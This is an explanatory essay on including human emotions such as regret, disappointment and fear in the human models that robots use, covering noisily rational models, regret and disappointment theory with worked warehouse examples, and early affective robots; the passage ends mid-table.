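# Modelling human emotion in decision-making for human-robot interaction

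## What does an emotion-blind model of the operator leave out?

Human-robot interaction is the study and design of robots that work with or for people. The operator is the person who supervises the robot, assists it or receives its help. To plan its own actions, the robot needs to estimate what the operator will choose, so engineers give it a human model, which is a rule for predicting or interpreting the operator's choices. Most human models represent the operator as someone who calculates, perhaps with random errors. But people's choices also depend on how they already feel and how they expect to feel afterwards. A human model that includes neither influence is emotion-blind.

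### The robot option and the human option

Jiang and Wang (2018), in *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, describe a choice that recurs in many human-robot teams. In their example, one warehouse worker supervises several robots that pick goods off shelves. The robots' grippers cannot handle every object, but each robot can recognise the object in front of it and estimate its chance of success. It can attempt the pick itself (the robot option). A success involves almost no loss, while a failure drops and damages the goods. Or it can call the worker (the human option), who never fails but has to leave other work and walk over, so every call involves some loss.

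The usual way to settle the matter is by expected value, the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Call the worker when

c_H < (1 − p) × c_F

where c_H is the sure cost of the worker's help, p is the robot's chance of success and c_F is the cost of a failed pick. Suppose a dropped item costs $30 and the robot fails one time in ten. The robot option then costs $3 on average. If the worker's time costs $2, the robot should call; if it costs $4, the robot should try the pick. The choice is only interesting when a failure costs more than the help does, since otherwise the robot should never call, whatever the odds.

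### Three models of the operator

Control engineers studying pilots and gunners needed a model of how a person steers, and Kleinman, Baron and Levison published an influential one in 1970. *Towards Modeling Human Information Processing and Control in Economic Systems* (Kleinman, 1974) describes how it works. The operator watches a display of how far the vehicle has strayed from its course, and receives the signal about a fifth of a second late, with random error that grows with the size of the signal. The operator estimates the vehicle's true state from these noisy readings, projects the estimate forward to make up for the delay, and applies the correction that minimises the average squared deviation plus a penalty for abrupt control movements. Kleinman reported close agreement with data from hovering and landing tasks, so the approach has a good record for trained people doing continuous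 steering. But the model limits the operator only in perception, attention and muscle, so it predicts the same behaviour from a frightened pilot as from a calm one unless the modeller changes the numbers by hand.

The expected-utility maximiser comes from economics and suits one-off choices better. The modeller replaces each outcome's money value with its utility, meaning how desirable the outcome is to this person, and then weights it by probability as before. Rick and Loewenstein (2008) point out in *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior* that going from $1 to $2 need not bring the same happiness as going from $101 to $102, though both are gains of $1.

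As Rick and Loewenstein point out, the theory allows utility to include the feelings a person expects an outcome to bring, but most economists regarded a detailed account of those feelings as a subject for other fields. The model is emotion-blind only if the modeller leaves these feelings out of the utility, which for a warehouse would typically consist of time, wages and breakages.

Robotics mostly uses the noisily rational model, also known as the Boltzmann model. It makes better actions more likely and treats mistakes as random. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, put its popularity down to its simplicity. The probability that a person takes action a is

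P(a) ∝ exp(θR(a))

where R(a) is the expected reward of the action and θ, the rationality coefficient, is zero or larger. To turn the right-hand side into a probability, one divides it by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. At θ = 0 every action is equally likely. As θ grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Applied to the warehouse, with the robot option costing $3 on average and rewards counted in dollars, the formula gives these chances that the worker would choose to step in:

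| θ | Help costs $2 (stepping in is better) | Help costs $4 (stepping in is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |

### Why random noise cannot stand in for emotion

Suppose a worker hates to see goods hit the floor and steps in nine times out of ten, even when help costs $4. No value of θ fits this behavior, because θ cannot be negative and the model therefore never gives the worse of two options a probability above one half. The closest fit is θ = 0, which predicts a coin toss even though the worker is quite predictable. Setting θ to zero also loses the correct prediction for the $2 case. Kwon and colleagues make the general point that when people reliably choose the worse action, the noisily rational model can do no better than assign equal probability to every action.

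Noise scatters an operator's choices around the best one, whereas an emotion may repeatedly push them in the same direction. *Limited or Biased* (2022), which models human investors, similarly distinguishes bounded behaviour, which shows up as random errors, from biased behaviour, which deviates systematically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts that the Boltzmann model of noisy rationality is useful but concludes that it cannot cover all the ways people fail to act optimally.

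There is some evidence that emotions affect how much risk people take. Research reviewed in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?* links the expectation of regret to cautious choices. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* reports that people dread bad outcomes more than they enjoy looking forward to good ones, and that this imbalance is associated with avoiding risk. Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, use regret theory, a model of choice built on comparisons between options, to account for risk-seeking as well, for instance when people choose between a certain loss and a likely loss that is only slightly larger.

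A model can capture a consistent emotional influence on a person's behaviour without representing emotion. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days running although route B is shorter. The standard Boltzmann model, given the goal of reaching the office, still predicts route B on the fifth day, because in that model past actions carry no information about the next one. Laidlaw and Dragan assign probabilities to whole policies (rules that fix what a person does in each situation) and update them as the person acts, so their model soon predicts route A. It does so whether the cause is habit, bias or a fear of the dog on route B, and for an operator with stable habits that could well be enough. But a tendency observed while the robots handle towels may be a poor guide when they handle glass, and a model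 that does not represent the cause gives little basis for predicting how the tendency will shift when conditions change.

Another objection is that a one-sided pattern of errors does not prove that emotion caused it. *Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) argues that random variation in a person's reasoning about probability can produce systematic biases, including conservatism, the tendency to keep estimates away from the extremes. An estimate of a very small probability has more room to err upwards than downwards, and a worker who mistakes a 5% failure rate for 10% will step in too often even without emotion. So the behaviour of the worker who steps in nine times out of ten refutes the model in which noise enters only at the final choice, but the cause could be either feeling or faulty estimation.

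### Regret, disappointment and fear

Regret is the feeling that another option would have turned out better, and disappointment is the feeling that the chosen option turned out worse than expected. *Different Attentional Patterns for Regret and Disappointment* distinguishes them by what a person compares with the actual outcome. In regret, it is the outcome of the rejected option; in disappointment, it is the other outcomes the chosen option might have produced. If the worker lets the robot try and it drops a vase, the worker may feel regret because they could have stepped in, and disappointment because the pick usually works. Stepping in has a known downside, so it can't turn out worse than expected, but the worker may still regret it on learning that the robot would have managed.

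Regret is hard to represent in a conventional utility model because the utility of each outcome depends on that outcome alone, whereas regret over a broken vase also depends on how the alternative would have turned out. A modeller can add regret only by letting the value of one option depend on the others available.

In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) class fear, anxiety and dread as immediate reactions to risk, and observe that these reactions often differ from a person's own assessment of the danger. Many people fear flying, though they know it is safe, and feel little fear of driving. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that when feeling and assessment conflict, the feeling often governs what the person does.

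The emotions defined above differ in when the person feels them. An anticipated emotion is one the person expects to feel after the outcome and takes into account when choosing, but does not yet feel. Regret and disappointment affect choices mainly in this way. An immediate emotion is felt at the moment of choice, and fear is the standard example. (Loewenstein and colleagues call immediate reactions to risk "anticipatory", which is easily confused with "anticipated".) Rick and Loewenstein divide immediate emotions into integral and incidental ones. Integral emotions arise from thinking about the decision, like the worker's alarm at a wobbling vase. Incidental emotions have unrelated causes, like a quarrel at home.

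How much of the usual decision model still applies depends on when the emotion occurs. Anticipated emotions can be included in the value of an outcome, so the operator is still weighing consequences. Incidental emotions cannot, because by definition they are unrelated to the consequences. The same worker, facing the same vase, odds and costs, may choose differently after the quarrel, but a human model based only on the options will predict the same choice on both days.

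The word "regret" also has a technical meaning in machine learning and robotics, where it usually refers to a shortfall from the best achievable result. *Let's Collaborate* (2022) gives the example of a robot that must build an arch either within a person's reach or out of it. Building within reach takes 1 unit of energy if the person cooperates and 7 if the person interferes. Building out of reach takes 5 in both cases. If the person interferes, building within reach has a regret of 2, because the robot used 7 units and could have used 5. If the person cooperates, building out of reach has a regret of 4. A regret-minimising robot therefore builds within reach, where the largest possible regret is smaller. This calculation resembles the comparison that a regretful person makes, but the example involves no emotion.

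### Four uses of a human model

How much harm an emotion-blind model does depends on what the system uses it for.

Prediction is the most familiar use. Kwon and colleagues describe a self-driving car waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver, whose light is yellow. The driver has a 95% chance of getting through, but failure could mean a ticket or a crash, and in their example braking is the better choice. A car with a noisily rational model expects the driver to brake and begins its turn. A risk-seeking driver accelerates. An error of this kind can injure someone within seconds, though it also shows itself at once, so engineers can compare the prediction with what the driver did. (Their own remedy, prospect theory, has no emotion term either.)

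Language models can make similar mistakes when they predict people. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict human choices between gambles. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the expected-value rule, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. Models have changed since, and Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced and larger ones give more human-like answers in tasks about preferences. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 newer models and found that their product choices shifted in human-like ways, but without the consistent reweighting of price and quality that a theory of human choice predicts. Both studies concern what the models themselves choose, not what they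 expect people to choose, so neither overturns the result of Liu and colleagues.

In the warehouse, the robot goes further and decides in the operator's place. Jiang and Wang want it to choose as the operator would, partly because earlier research found that teams perform better when their members share a mental model, and partly because it is "neither feasible nor moral" to make people think mechanically. An error is harder to catch than a wrong prediction because the operator never makes a decision that can be compared with the robot's. The operator just gets too many calls or too many breakages.

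Suppose instead that the system uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer the worker's goals from the worker's behaviour. The worker pays $4 to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a drop. A system that assumes expected-value choice infers that a drop costs the worker at least $40, although the item is worth $30 and the rest reflects the worker's dread. The system may then use that mistaken figure in tasks where the worker feels no dread. A human reviewer might not notice the error, because people also tend to assume that others act rationally. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between GPT-4o's inferences from other people's choices and those of human participants.

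An emotion-blind model is least suited to protecting the operator from distress, because that use requires the system to estimate what the operator feels. A worker may let the robot attempt every pick that the expected-value rule recommends, and dread each one. People often find ways to override their fears, as Loewenstein and colleagues note, so a model can predict such a worker's choices perfectly and still miss the strain. A good model of anticipated regret would not necessarily detect it either, because the regret people expect can differ from the regret they feel. Rick and Loewenstein describe a 2004 study of subway passengers by Gilbert, Morewedge, Risen and Wilson. Passengers who imagined missing a train expected to feel more regret if they missed it by one minute than by five, but the margin made no difference to the regret reported by passengers who had just missed one.

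## How did the first emotion-aware robots and agents work?

Engineers have built emotion into machines for three purposes, and the phrase "emotional robot" can refer to any of them. Some use emotion-like states to control the machine, so that a variable labelled "fear" makes a robot slow down or flee. Some make the machine display emotion, for instance on a face, so that people know how to treat it. Others make it represent what a person feels. Only this third approach gives the machine a fuller model of the operator, since a robot with a fear variable and an expressive face can still model the operator as choosing by expected value.

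Rosalind Picard's 1997 book *Affective Computing* gave the field its name, which covers all three purposes, but much of the early work was about the machine's own states.

### Why a machine might need something like emotion

The psychologist Ulric Neisser criticised early computer programs that simulated human thinking for working towards a single goal and having no emotions. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, largely accepted this criticism and set out what the programs lacked.

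Simon assumed that a mind can do only a few things at once and that it organises its goals in a hierarchy. Walking to the 1400 block, for example, breaks down into repeatedly walking one block and crossing one intersection. A subgoal ends when the mind achieves it, gets close enough to it, runs out of time or has tried a set of methods without success.

A mind of this kind can pursue many goals without any emotion. It can queue them, or look for actions that meet several criteria at once, as a chess program does when it protects its pieces while fighting for the centre. The queue works as long as the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each one arises well before it becomes critical. A warehouse robot can finish its pick before recharging if the low-battery warning comes early enough, but it has to interrupt the pick to deal with a forklift that is about to hit it.

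Deadlines create the need for an interrupt, regardless of the number of goals. According to Simon, part of an interrupt system must check almost continuously for urgent conditions, and that part must be able to set aside the current activity, which the system may later resume or abandon. In people, the triggers include signs of danger such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming associations in memory. Hunger grows with the hours since the last meal and interrupts other activity once it passes a threshold.

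Simon connects this mechanism with emotion because sudden, intense stimuli interrupt what a person is doing, arouse the body, and coincide with reported feelings. He interprets the evidence as showing that the interruption in the brain causes the bodily arousal, rather than the other way round. The account fits fear and startle well, but regret less so, since a person who regrets a past choice usually has no deadline to meet.

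Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued in *Why robots will have emotions* that emotions involve complex interactions between motives. When something fulfils or violates one motive, in reality or in imagination, it can disturb the processes that serve others. Sloman (1990) later agreed that the paper had treated emotions as emergent, arising from the behaviours a system needs in order to survive. On that view, a robot with enough competing motives will develop something like fear even if nobody programs a fear module.

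The interruptions need control too, because an agent that stopped to consider every new goal would get little done. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) describes a filter with an adjustable threshold. Each new goal gets a quick, rough score for importance and urgency, called its insistence, and only goals that score high enough receive attention. Because the score is rough, a busy robot may screen out a warning it should have heeded.

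According to *Analysis of a model of emotions*, many theorists concluded that a machine with limited power and knowledge would have to be emotional to survive in a difficult world. Simon's reasoning supports only the need for interrupts and priorities. An industrial robot with an emergency stop also detects a hazard and drops its current task, but few people would call it afraid. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, asked how to validate emotion models and argued that the concepts needed clarifying. Until researchers agree on what would count as fear in a robot, they can test whether a mechanism works but not whether it should be called fear.

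### One event in the Ortony-Clore-Collins scheme

An interrupt mechanism determines when a machine changes course, but not which emotion an event causes. According to appraisal theories, a person evaluates an event against their goals, and this appraisal determines which emotion they feel, such as anger, shame or relief.

Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins published a scheme in 1988 that many programmers adopted. Hoey (2021) summarises it in *Lecture 6* as a set of positive or negative reactions to events, agents and objects, from which a system for virtual actors builds 26 emotions.

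When the warehouse worker lets the robot pick up a vase, they are displeased at the prospect of a drop, which the scheme classes as fear. If the pick succeeds, the fear gives way to relief. If the vase breaks, the worker feels distress because the event goes against their goal of keeping the goods intact. If they hold the robot responsible and disapprove of its action, they feel reproach, which combines with distress to form anger. If they instead disapprove of their own decision to let the robot try, they feel shame, which combines with distress to form remorse. The worker may also come to dislike the robot as an object, whatever it does next.

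Regret has no exact counterpart among these emotions. Remorse comes closest, but it requires the worker to disapprove of what they did. A worker can regret not stepping in and still think letting the robot try was the right decision given the odds.

Before a program can use the scheme to appraise the broken vase, it also needs to be given the worker's goals and how the breakage affects them. For computer games, *GAMYGDALA* (Popescu, Broekens and van Someren, 2013) leaves this to the developer, who defines each character's goals and marks how each game event relates to them. The software then derives the emotion. This is reasonable in a game, where the developer invented the characters, but a robot cannot observe an operator's goals and beliefs. The same broken vase produces anger or remorse depending on whom the operator blames, and the robot would have to infer that judgement before it could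 use the scheme to model the operator.

### How a pet robot learned to fear a flute

In *When Robots Weep*, Velásquez (1998) gave emotion a direct part in an agent's decisions. His architecture combined emotions, drives and behaviours, and let the agent form emotional memories that biased its later choices. He developed several software agents with it and was using it to control a pet robot. His doctoral thesis, also called *When Robots Weep* (Velásquez, 2007), shows how such a memory forms in Yuppy, a robot he describes as an "ugly pet".

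Yuppy's control system contains what Velásquez calls affect programs, including ones for fear, joy, distress and surprise. Each is a mode of operation that adjusts perception, attention, learning and movement together to deal with one kind of situation. Detectors for particular stimuli, called releasers, activate the programs. Some releasers are built in, such as the fear program's detector for a blue pony-shaped pool toy, which stands in for a predator.

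When the pony appears, activity in the fear program rises. Once this activity passes a threshold, it tends to suppress the other affect programs and the robot flees. Below the threshold, several programs can be active together and influence the robot's behaviour without triggering a specific response. Velásquez uses these low levels of activity to represent moods. A robot in a slightly fearful mood flees with less provocation, much as the worker in a bad mood after a quarrel might step in sooner.

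The learning experiment paired the pony with notes from a flute. At first the notes had no effect on the fear program. Velásquez then presented pony and note together, and the program formed a new releaser for that sound. The strength of the link, w, changes according to

Δw = w(−1 + x)y + (1 − w)xy

where x is the activity of the new sound releaser and y is the activity of the fear program. Multiplied out, this becomes

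Δw = y(x − w)

If the fear program is inactive, y is zero and the robot learns nothing, as happened when it first heard the flute alone. If the note and fear occur together, w moves towards x in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose that x and y both equal 1 and that the robot applies 30% of the calculated change each time. Then w goes from 0 to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over three pairings. If the robot flees once w reaches 0.6, the note alone will make it flee after the third pairing. In the actual experiment, the note produced some activity in the fear program after one pairing and made the robot flee after several more.

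Once Yuppy has learned the link, the note itself activates the fear program, so playing the note in safety makes y positive and strengthens the link further. An animal usually loses its fear if it keeps hearing the signal with no predator, but under this equation alone, Yuppy's fear would persist.

Velásquez also separated how strongly a stimulus affects the robot from how much the robot's current needs make it matter. For an affect program i at time t,

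I(t) = A(t) × M(t)

where A is the affective value of the stimulus, M is the influence of the robot's needs and I is the resulting incentive value. A charging station with an affective value of 0.8 has no pull on a robot with a full battery, for which M is zero, and a pull of 0.8 when M reaches 1.

The flute experiment used a physical robot with real sensors, which makes it more convincing than a simulation. But it only compared Yuppy before and after training. Without a comparison to a robot that learns to avoid dangerous sounds without a fear program, it does not show whether the emotional architecture improved the robot's decisions. The experiment also did not study fear in people.

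### Emotions as signals

*Artificial Emotions as Dynamic Modulators of Individual and Group Behavior* (Guzzi, Giusti and colleagues, 2018) uses emotions both to control robots moving through a shared space and to show each robot's internal state to the others. Each robot condenses many measurements, such as its speed and the obstacles around it, into a few numbers between 0 and 1, one for each emotion. All of these numbers influence its behaviour, but it broadcasts only the dominant emotion to its neighbours, which needs only a coloured light. To avoid flickering between two emotions, the robot keeps the current one as dominant until it has weakened enough or another has grown enough.

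| Emotion | Trigger | Effect on the robot | Effect on its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | Little free space and many frustrated neighbours | Slows down and takes more care | None specified |
| Frustration | Slow progress towards the target | Gets away from crowds | None specified |
| Urgency | A deadline is close | Takes less care | Take more care |
| Confusion | Many changes of direction | Slows down | Take more care and become readier to help |

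Guzzi and colleagues report from their own related experiments that adding these emotions improved navigation: it prevented deadlocks, favoured robots with urgent tasks and helped robots with faulty sensing. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the flute experiment provides. But the benefit may well come from sharing a short summary of each robot's situation, and engineers could have called the same four signals "crowded", "slow", "late" and "lost".

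Kismet, a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, exchanged emotional signals with people. *A Motivational System for Regulating Human-Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 1998) presented the motivational side of the project. According to the lecture slides *"Emotional" Robots*, Kismet learned from labelled examples to tell a friendly voice from a chiding one. This is a small step towards representing a person's emotion, and other robots have tried to detect anxiety from bodily signals such as heart rate. But to predict what an annoyed person will choose, a robot would also need a rule that connects the annoyance to the decision.

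### Appraisal and coping

Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella built EMA, short for "emotion and adaptation", to model emotion in virtual humans, which are computer characters that behave like people. Gratch and Marsella (2004) draw on psychological theories that pair appraisal with coping, which guides how a person responds to that appraisal. Hoey (2021), in *Lecture 5*, reports their claim that EMA was the first computational model of coping.

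EMA needs a detailed representation of the character's situation to do this. Gratch and Marsella's *Technical Details of a Domain-independent Framework for Modeling Emotion* specifies how EMA represents causal events, beliefs, desires, intentions and actions. For a virtual warehouse worker, these would include the desire to keep the vase intact, the belief that the robot might drop it and the knowledge that stepping in would prevent this.

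Appraisal and coping then form a loop. The worker appraises the likely drop as a threat and feels fear. The worker can cope by stepping in, which removes the danger, or by deciding that nobody will miss the vase, which leaves the danger but changes what the worker thinks of it. Either response changes how the worker sees the situation, so the next appraisal produces a weaker fear or a different emotion.

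Some emotional reactions are very fast and others are quite slow, and some theorists explain the difference by positing a separate appraisal process for each. Marsella and Gratch (2009), in *EMA*, reject this because it confuses appraisal with inference. They propose a single automatic process that appraises the person's current interpretation of events. For example, the worker might hear a crash and be alarmed at once, then work out over the next half-minute that the robot dropped an empty box. Each appraisal is immediate, and only the reasoning between them takes time. This implies that a robot that has to anticipate the worker's reaction must keep track of what the worker currently believes, even when those beliefs are about to change.

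Coping makes it harder to predict a person's choice from their emotion. The same fear can lead one worker to step in and another to look away, so a robot that correctly detects fear may still predict the wrong choice. It would also need to know how that worker usually copes. EMA does represent this difference, whereas a human model with a single number for caution would treat fear as having the same effect on both workers.

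### Regret in a learning agent

Later work tries to derive emotions from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. When experience leads to a different estimate, the program corrects the old one using the difference between the two, called the temporal-difference error. *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret* (Broekens and Dai, 2019) starts from a theory that treats all emotions as assessments of this error. Earlier simulations had applied the theory to joy, distress, hope and fear.

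For regret, Broekens and Dai use the formula

Regret(a) = max_b Q_new(s, b) − Q_new(s, a)

where b stands for any action available in the situation and "new" refers to the estimates after the agent has learned the outcome. Regret is zero if the chosen action is still the best one. Otherwise it equals the amount by which the best alternative now exceeds it. An earlier model had treated regret as the gap between the actual outcome and the anticipated one, which is much closer to disappointment.

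To test the formula, they let a simulated agent learn a maze with a candy worth 20 points in one corner and a target worth 30 in another. After 39 training rounds it had learned to go to the target. They then lowered the target's value and sent the agent through once more. If the target falls to 29, the agent receives less than it expected, but the target still beats the candy and there is no regret. If it falls to 10, the agent could have had 20, so the regret at the fork between the two corners is 10 points. At −30 it is 50. (These sums leave out the discount that the agent applies to later rewards.)

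It was harder to attach the regret to the right action. A person would presumably regret the turn at the fork, but two common ways of updating the estimates placed the regret elsewhere. With Q-learning, the agent assigned regret only to its last step, because the actions it had not taken kept their old, high values, which stopped the drop in value from reaching earlier steps. With SARSA, which follows the actions the agent actually took, a large drop in the reward spread regret over the whole path, including steps before the fork, when the agent could still have gone the other way. The agent assigned regret mainly to the fork only when it simulated each available action many times at every point along its path and averaged the results. Broekens and Dai compare this to how people imagine what would have happened if they had acted differently.

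That comparison is plausible, and it fits an earlier finding the authors cite, that people who recall a situation they regret tend to imagine changing their own actions. But the experiment had no human participants, and the authors decided which pattern of regret looked human. They compared three ways of computing regret with each other, not with an agent that lacked regret, so the results do not show that regret improved the agent's choices.

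The formula also gives a questionable answer for a sensible gamble that turned out badly. Suppose again that the robot option costs $3 on average and help costs $4, and that the robot drops a $30 vase. One drop does not change the odds, so if the agent simulates both options many times, letting the robot try still costs less on average and the regret is zero. A worker might well regret not getting help, because this time $4 would have saved $30. For this reason, Jiang and Wang, whose robots use regret theory to decide when to call the operator, compare the options outcome by outcome before the robot makes its attempt.

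## How do regret and disappointment change a choice?

The outcome-by-outcome comparison comes from regret theory, which David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982. They wanted to explain why people's choices between gambles often conflict with expected utility. Some researchers attributed these conflicts to the mental effort of choosing consistently. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, suggested that describing outcomes only in money omits regret, a loss that people may accept a lower return to avoid.

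### Regret theory and the function Q

Regret theory starts with the possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything the person is unsure about, so each option has exactly one outcome in that state. The warehouse choice has two states, one in which the robot's grip would hold and one in which it would slip. One of these is true even if the worker steps in and the robot never tries.

Herweg and Müller (2019), in *Regret Theory and Salience Theory*, write M(x, y) for the satisfaction of getting x in a state where the other option would have given y. Choosing the other option would have brought M(y, x), so the choice depends on the gap between the two. In Loomes and Sugden's original version, this gap depends only on the difference between x and y in utility:

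M(x, y) − M(y, x) = Q(x − y)

To compare the human option with the robot option, work out Q in each state, multiply it by the state's probability and add up the results:

net advantage of the human option = Σ p_s × Q(h_s − r_s)

where p_s is the probability of state s, and h_s and r_s are the outcomes of the human and robot options in that state. If the total is positive, the person chooses human help.

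Q is odd, meaning Q(−d) = −Q(d), because swapping x and y in the definition reverses the sign. It is also increasing, because a larger difference counts for more. But the straight line Q(d) = d has both properties, and when utility equals money, it gives the expected-value rule. Andersson, Scholtz and Zheng (2023) note in *Measuring regret theory in the health and financial domain* that any linear Q makes the same predictions as expected utility.

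For regret to change a choice, large differences have to count more than proportionally. Loomes and Sugden therefore assume that Q is convex for positive differences, so that one difference of 10 outweighs two differences of 5. Herweg and Müller explain this as regret aversion, meaning that one large regret hurts more than two small ones that add up to the same amount. This explanation is plausible, but Loomes and Sugden also needed convexity to reproduce choices people had already made in experiments, so those choices give it little independent support. When Andersson and colleagues tested for convexity in about 1,000 people, most did not fit the assumption.

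### Two cases in which regret reverses the choice

Let a failed pick cost 1, treat utility as equal to money, and let

Q(d) = d + 4d³

The last column of the table shows how much weight each unit of difference receives.

| Difference d | Q(d) | Q(d) / d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.16 | 1.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 2.44 | 3.25 |
| 0.85 | 3.31 | 3.89 |

Jiang and Wang also adjust the probabilities, because people tend to treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. The original theory and the cases below don't adjust them, so any departure from expected value in these cases comes from Q.

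In case A, the robot fails one time in ten and help costs 0.15. (For a $30 vase, that is $4.50.) The robot option costs 0.10 on average, so expected value picks the robot. Under regret theory, the worker who gets help is 0.15 worse off if the robot would have succeeded and 0.85 better off if it would have failed:

0.9 × Q(−0.15) + 0.1 × Q(0.85) = −0.147 + 0.331 ≈ +0.18

The total is positive, so the worker steps in. A vase rarely breaks when $4.50 would have saved it, but the difference is so large that Q multiplies it nearly fourfold.

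In case B, the robot fails eight times in ten and help costs 0.75, or $22.50. Now the robot option costs 0.80 on average and expected value picks the human. The regret calculation gives

0.2 × Q(−0.75) + 0.8 × Q(0.25) = −0.488 + 0.250 ≈ −0.24

so the worker lets the robot try. It will probably fail, but help would then have saved only 0.25. Paying 0.75 for help that turns out to have been unnecessary is the larger regret.

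The same function makes the worker risk-averse in case A and risk-seeking in case B. To see where the switch happens, suppose that help costs exactly as much as the robot option does on average, so that both equal the failure probability p. The worker then prefers help if

p × Q(1 − p) > (1 − p) × Q(p)

Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) gives

Q(1 − p) / (1 − p) > Q(p) / p

Since Q(d)/d rises with d, this holds whenever 1 − p is larger than p, meaning the robot fails less than half the time. When failure is unlikely, the worker will pay more for help than the robot costs on average. When failure is likely, they will take the risk unless help is sufficiently cheaper than that average. With this Q, they would pay up to about 0.23 for help in case A, where the robot costs 0.10 on average, and up to about 0.67 in case B, where it costs 0.80.

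An engineer might try to get the same result by raising the price of breakages. That would reproduce the choice in case A, but it would make help look even better in case B.

The size of the stakes also affects the choice. If every cost in case A shrinks to a tenth, so that failure costs 0.1 and help costs 0.015, the same Q gives a net advantage of about −0.005 and the worker lets the robot try. This happens because Q is almost straight for small differences. Jiang and Wang divide each difference by the range of costs before applying Q, because earlier research found that this range affects how people evaluate costs. If the range shrinks along with the stakes, their version predicts the same choice for a cheap mug as for an expensive vase.

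### Is it rational to pay to avoid regret?

Bell, Loomes and Sugden, who developed regret theory, did not regard these choices as errors. Bell argued that including regret could make expected utility a better guide to what people should choose, as well as a better predictor of what they do choose. Loomes and Sugden held that people who feel regret make no mistake in taking it into account. *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Wang, 1989) gives the underlying reason: nobody should expect the axioms of rational choice to hold if the analysis omits something the person cares about.

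This argument works best when the person who avoids the regret also pays for avoiding it. Over 1,000 picks like case A, always calling the worker costs 150 and always letting the robot try costs about 100, a difference of about 50 broken vases. If the employer bears that cost, the worker's peace of mind may not justify it. The argument also assumes that people will feel the regret they expect, but they may not. The subway passengers overestimated how much narrowly missing a train would bother them.

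### Disappointment theory

In a later paper, *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell (1985) observes that winning $10,000 as the top prize in a lottery may make a person much happier than getting $10,000 as the lowest prize. Bell also describes a $5,000 bonus that delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. In both examples, the person compares the outcome with what they expected.

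In the simplest version of the theory, the expectation is the option's expected value, and both disappointment and its opposite, elation, are proportional to the surprise. Take a robot that fails with probability p, at a cost of 1. The worker expects −p. A success beats this by p, and a failure falls short of it by 1 − p. If each unit of good surprise adds e to the worker's satisfaction and each unit of bad surprise subtracts g, the average effect is

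(1 − p) × e × p − p × g × (1 − p) = −(g − e) × p(1 − p)

Writing k for g − e gives Bell's penalty, which for other stakes has to be multiplied by the gap between the best and worst outcomes:

value = expected value − k × p(1 − p) × spread

The penalty is largest when success and failure are equally likely, and it is zero for a sure outcome such as human help. With k = 1, the robot option is worth −0.10 − 0.09 = −0.19 in case A and −0.80 − 0.16 = −0.96 in case B. Human help is worth −0.15 and −0.75, so it is the better option in both cases once disappointment is included.

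| Model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Robot | Human |
| Regret, with Q(d) = d + 4d³ | Human | Robot |
| Bell's disappointment penalty, with k = 1 | Human | Human |

The result also holds for values of k other than 1. Any value above about 0.56 favours the human in case A, and no positive value favours the robot in case B. Values above 1 are hard to believe, since a person with k = 2 would refuse a free lottery ticket with a small chance of a prize, for fear of being let down.

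Case B therefore separates regret from Bell's version of disappointment. This matters because the economist Paul Anand had worried that attempts to measure regret might also measure disappointment. *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret* (Bell, 1985) responded to this concern.

But the separation depends on disappointment being proportional to the surprise. If it grows faster, for example if 4d³ is added to the value of each outcome, where d is now the difference from the expected value, the robot option is worth about −0.39 in case A and −0.42 in case B. The worker then chooses the human in A and the robot in B, as under regret theory. Loomes and Sugden's 1986 version of disappointment theory allows this kind of growth. Laciana and Weber (2008) combined both emotions in one model and found that the regret and disappointment terms had to curve in opposite directions to reproduce a well-known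 pattern of choices between gambles. Since the theories differ on how disappointment grows with surprise, a worker who picks the robot in case B need not be avoiding regret. *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) describes an experiment designed to measure the relative importance of the two emotions.

Disappointment also makes the timing of information matter. Bell suggested that people may care about how a lottery is resolved, as well as about its prizes and odds. If a robot signals a firm grip and then drops the vase, the worker is more disappointed than if it had given no signal, because the signal raised the worker's expectations.

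### Why the pairing of outcomes matters

In disappointment theory and prospect theory, an option's value depends only on its own outcomes and probabilities. Regret theory predicts that a choice can also depend on which outcomes of the two options occur together. This prediction does not depend on the exact shape of the disappointment function.

The common ratio effect, a reversal in people's preferences between lotteries, shows the difference. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four, so under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first should also prefer it in the second.

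To apply regret theory, let $4,000 be one unit, so that $3,000 is 0.75. In the first choice, the sure $3,000 has a net advantage of about +0.24. The second choice depends on how the organiser draws the winners. If each ticket has its own draw, there are four states:

| State | Probability | Difference in favour of the $4,000 ticket | Q |
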